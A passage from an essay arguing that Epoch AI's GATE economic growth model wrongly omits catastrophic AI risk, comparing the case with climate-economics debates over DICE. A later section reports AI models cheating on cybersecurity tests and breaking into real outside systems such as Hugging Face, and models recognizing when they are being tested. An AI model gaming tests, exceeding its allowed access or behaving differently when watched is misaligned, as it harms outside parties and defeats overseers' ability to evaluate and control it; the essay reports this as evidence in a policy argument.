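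The official position has hardly changed since. In *Making sense of AI*, its current mission statement, Epoch AI promises to study facts "without an agenda". In *For press*, it calls itself "nonadvocacy" and lists seven areas in which its researchers can comment, which include data centers and economic forecasting but not catastrophic risk.

Its main funder doesn't appear to have asked for a change either. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $68 million grant to Epoch AI over three years, more than double what the foundation gave over the previous four. The money will help Epoch AI roughly triple its capacity and add programs on the economics of AI. The announcement is about AI safety but doesn't mention a risk program at Epoch AI.

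Epoch AI's range of topics has widened a little. In June 2026, it published an article on how to share out wealth after AI can do all human work, which is close to one of Sevilla's worries. Phil Trammell, who co-wrote the article, had earlier built the model of extinction risk and growth with Leopold Aschenbrenner, so Epoch AI has access to someone who knows how to put a catastrophe into a growth model. But none of its recent economics titles, up to October 2026, is about catastrophe.

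### When a separate estimate is enough

Suppose the world has to choose between a cautious plan for AI investment and a crash plan. A growth model that leaves out catastrophe values the cautious plan at $100 trillion and the crash plan at $130 trillion. A separate team of risk analysts estimates that a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Cautious plan | Crash plan |
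|---|---|---|
| Value in the growth model | $100 trillion | $130 trillion |
| Value if the risk is 5% under both plans | $50 trillion | $80 trillion |
| Value if the risk is 5% under the cautious plan and 10% under the crash plan | $50 trillion | $30 trillion |

If the risk is 5 percent under both plans, the expected loss is $50 trillion either way, and the crash plan is still better by $30 trillion. It would be better by the same amount if the risk were 10 percent under both, although the cautious plan would then be no better than building no AI. So when the plan doesn't affect the risk, growth modelers can rank the two plans correctly without knowing how big the risk is.

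If the crash plan raises the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 10 percent, the cautious plan is better by $20 trillion and the growth model ranks the two wrongly. Adding the sentence "AI also carries a serious risk of catastrophe" doesn't correct the ranking, because that sentence is just as true when the crash plan is better. Readers need to know how much risk the crash plan adds. With these numbers, the cautious plan is better if the crash plan adds more than 3 percentage points.

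The risks can be stated separately from a growth forecast. Suppose the growth modelers predict that world output will double by 2035 under the crash plan if people survive, and the risk analysts put the chance of survival at 90 percent. A reader can combine the two and conclude that output has a 90 percent chance of doubling. Nobody has to change the growth model, even if the crash plan causes some of the danger.

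With only two plans, a careful reader who learned the extra risk could still correct the ranking, because the growth model gives a value for each plan. GATE's planner chooses among countless plans, and the $25 trillion comes from the best one alone. Let x be the amount of investment, W(x) the welfare it brings if people survive, and S(x) the chance that they do survive, with death scored as zero. GATE finds the x with the highest W(x). A planner who takes the danger into account wants the highest S(x) × W(x), which occurs where

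W′(x)/W(x) = −S′(x)/S(x)

The left side is the percentage gain in welfare from a little more investment, and the right side is the resulting percentage fall in the chance of survival. At GATE's optimum the left side is zero, because the planner has invested until any more would add no welfare. So if extra investment adds any risk, GATE's optimum is too high, unless GATE also leaves out benefits that offset that risk, such as cures.

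The error from leaving out catastrophe could be trivial or enormous, depending on how fast the risk rises with investment and how much welfare the world would lose by investing less. Neither can be worked out from the optimal level of investment alone. Epoch AI could help by publishing the welfare that GATE calculates at many levels of investment, such as $1 trillion, $5 trillion and $25 trillion. Other people could then estimate the risk at each level. Anyone deciding how much to invest would need both sets of figures.

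Separate estimates of AI's gains and risks can mislead even if investment has no effect on the risk, because AI may be most dangerous in the same futures in which it is most valuable. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI stalls, which brings no gains and no danger. Otherwise it advances rapidly, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a gain of $200 trillion if catastrophe is avoided. Growth modelers who leave out catastrophe report an average gain of $100 trillion, and risk analysts report an average risk of 10 percent. A reader who combines the two by multiplying $100 trillion by 90 percent gets $90 trillion, but the correct figure is $80 trillion, because all of the gains come in futures where the risk is 20 percent.

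GATE makes this harder to correct because it can't simulate some of the fastest futures. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, interviewed Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project and now works at Google DeepMind. Erdil put the chance that AI rapidly improves its own software over the next three years at perhaps 10 to 20 percent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated him, put it above 50 percent. Kokotajlo also thought people would probably lose control of AI within a few years unless companies slowed down substantially. GATE can't simulate such rapid software improvement, so a reader who attaches Kokotajlo's risk of losing control to GATE's growth path is combining the risk from one future with the growth from another.

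### Uncertain numbers and forced answers

Epoch AI accepts much uncertainty elsewhere in GATE. The model's documentation gives a range for the most computation the world could ever do in a year, and the top of the range is about six million times the bottom. To estimate how much the world spends on chip research, Epoch AI started with Intel's budget and assumed that about a hundred companies spend steadily smaller amounts, following a standard mathematical pattern. These are sensible ways to get rough numbers, and a modeler could treat the hazard rate similarly, giving it a wide range and a default of zero so that users have to switch it on, as they do with the R&D wedge.

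The comparison is a little unfair to Epoch AI. Physics limits how much heat computers can give off, and chip companies publish their research budgets, but there is no comparable evidence for a hazard rate because AI has never killed most of humanity.

The worry about forcing an answer is also reasonable. In Jones's models, a small change in the hazard rate can reverse the advice, and a modeler who disliked the $25 trillion figure could probably find a hazard rate that reduced it to almost anything. But leaving out the hazard rate also influences the answer, because it has the same effect as setting the rate to zero. Jones handles this by showing results for a range of values. A modeler could also choose the range before running the model, so that nobody could adjust it to get a preferred result.

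### How climate economists handled catastrophe

Economists had a similar argument about DICE, William Nordhaus's climate model. Nordhaus included the risk of catastrophe in the model's damage estimates. For a version published in 2000, he and Joseph Boyer used a survey of experts to estimate the chance that warming would permanently cut the world's income by about 30 percent. They put that chance at 1.2 percent for 2.5 °C of warming and 6.8 percent for 6 °C. Their damage estimate added together the ordinary losses from warming and the amount people would pay to avoid that risk.

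Martin Weitzman, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), argued that this kind of estimate can miss most of the danger. Scientists can't rule out extreme warming. If its probability shrinks slowly at higher temperatures while the harm grows quickly, the expected loss has no upper limit. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". To get a finite answer, a modeler has to decide how bad the worst outcome can be, which requires something like a value of a statistical life for civilization as a whole. An AI growth model that includes extinction requires the same kind of number.

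Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about how slowly the probabilities shrink and how strongly people want to avoid ruin. Taken literally, it implies that society should pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of disaster. He also thought that governments could learn about the danger and respond. When he tried extreme settings in DICE, the economy was ruined only when the climate was very sensitive, damages were very steep and emissions were not cut.

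Robert Pindyck criticized the models on different grounds in *Climate Change Policy* (2013), calling them "close to useless" for analyzing policy, partly because modelers had little theory or data behind their damage equations and could say almost nothing about catastrophe. He also argued that precise-looking results gave people a false sense of knowledge. That argument is the best support for Epoch AI's caution, because a hazard rate in GATE could create the same false confidence.

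Pindyck still wanted economists to account for catastrophe in their advice, but by estimating it directly, without a complicated model. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), he asked experts how likely climate change was to cause an extreme loss, such as a fall of 20 percent or more in GDP, and how far the world would have to cut emissions to prevent it. He used their answers to calculate the average harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, which came to $200 or more, or $80 to $100 when he removed outliers and kept only the experts who were confident in their answers.

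His method is an example of a useful separate estimate because he asked both how large the danger was and how much action would reduce it. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites gives probabilities of extinction, but not how much they would change if the world invested less.

DICE's recommended policy allowed about 2.6 °C of warming by 2100 in the 2007 version, about 3.5 °C in the 2016 version, and about 2.7 °C in the 2023 version, which Lint Barrage and Nordhaus published in 2024. The newest version adds a loss of about 1 percent of output at 3 °C of warming to cover tipping points, such as the collapse of ice sheets. Barrage and Nordhaus also updated the climate science and the discount rate, so the new damage estimate explains only part of the drop from 3.5 °C.

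The history of DICE gives some support to both sides. The early estimate of catastrophe was not much better than a guess, and including it may have persuaded some readers that the model had dealt with the danger. But critics could explain what was wrong with the number and later modelers could replace it, whereas GATE's critics can only point out that the number is missing.

### Whether the evidence is still too thin

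When Sevilla said in early 2025 that the evidence about risk was too weak, much of the case for danger rested on theory and laboratory experiments. AI companies have since reported serious misbehavior outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Alexander Barry explained in Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They used at least three previously unknown security flaws. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and blamed it partly on models that cheat to get a higher score and keep working on tasks that seem impossible.

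Anthropic reported similar behavior in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). In four incidents, its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

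This evidence is clearly good enough for Epoch AI to write about, since Barry's article came out the day after OpenAI's disclosure. He called the models' decision to attack a real company "one very important aspect" of the incident, but he mostly discussed whether people should have expected the models to be capable of it. That subject is ordinary for Epoch AI, which has always measured what AI can do.

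But the incidents don't provide a probability of catastrophe. Aviation regulators can estimate how often near misses lead to crashes because they have records of both, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. The testers had also given these models hacking tasks, and people were able to stop the models afterward. A catastrophe would require AI that people could not stop, and nobody knows how likely today's failures are to develop into that.

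People who know this evidence well still reach very different conclusions. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), who leads the new alignment research organization Resolution, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. A departing Anthropic safety researcher puts it at more than 10 percent over the next ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, warned of a "meaningful risk" that people will soon lose control for good, though he didn't give a number. These warnings are a good reason to take the danger seriously, but a modeler would still need to know how much investment changes it.

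Sevilla said that Epoch AI might discuss risk more once it had more evidence, but good evidence may become harder to get as AI becomes more dangerous. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by a researcher who has spent almost five years at OpenAI, argues that models are becoming too good at recognizing when people are watching them. If so, future tests will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave without human control, and models will look safer than they are. Some evidence supports this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases.

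Modelers can still include some harms without estimating the chance of extinction. Companies know what they spend on monitoring their models, for example, and GATE could include a cost like that as easily as it includes the failure rate of chips.

Modelers can also work out how much extra risk would cancel the benefits of investing more. The break-even risk for a one-year speed-up, calculated earlier, depends on an estimate of the benefits and a value for human life, but not on the probability that AI will kill everyone. Potlogea and Ho could have reported such a threshold no matter how little evidence there is about the risk itself.
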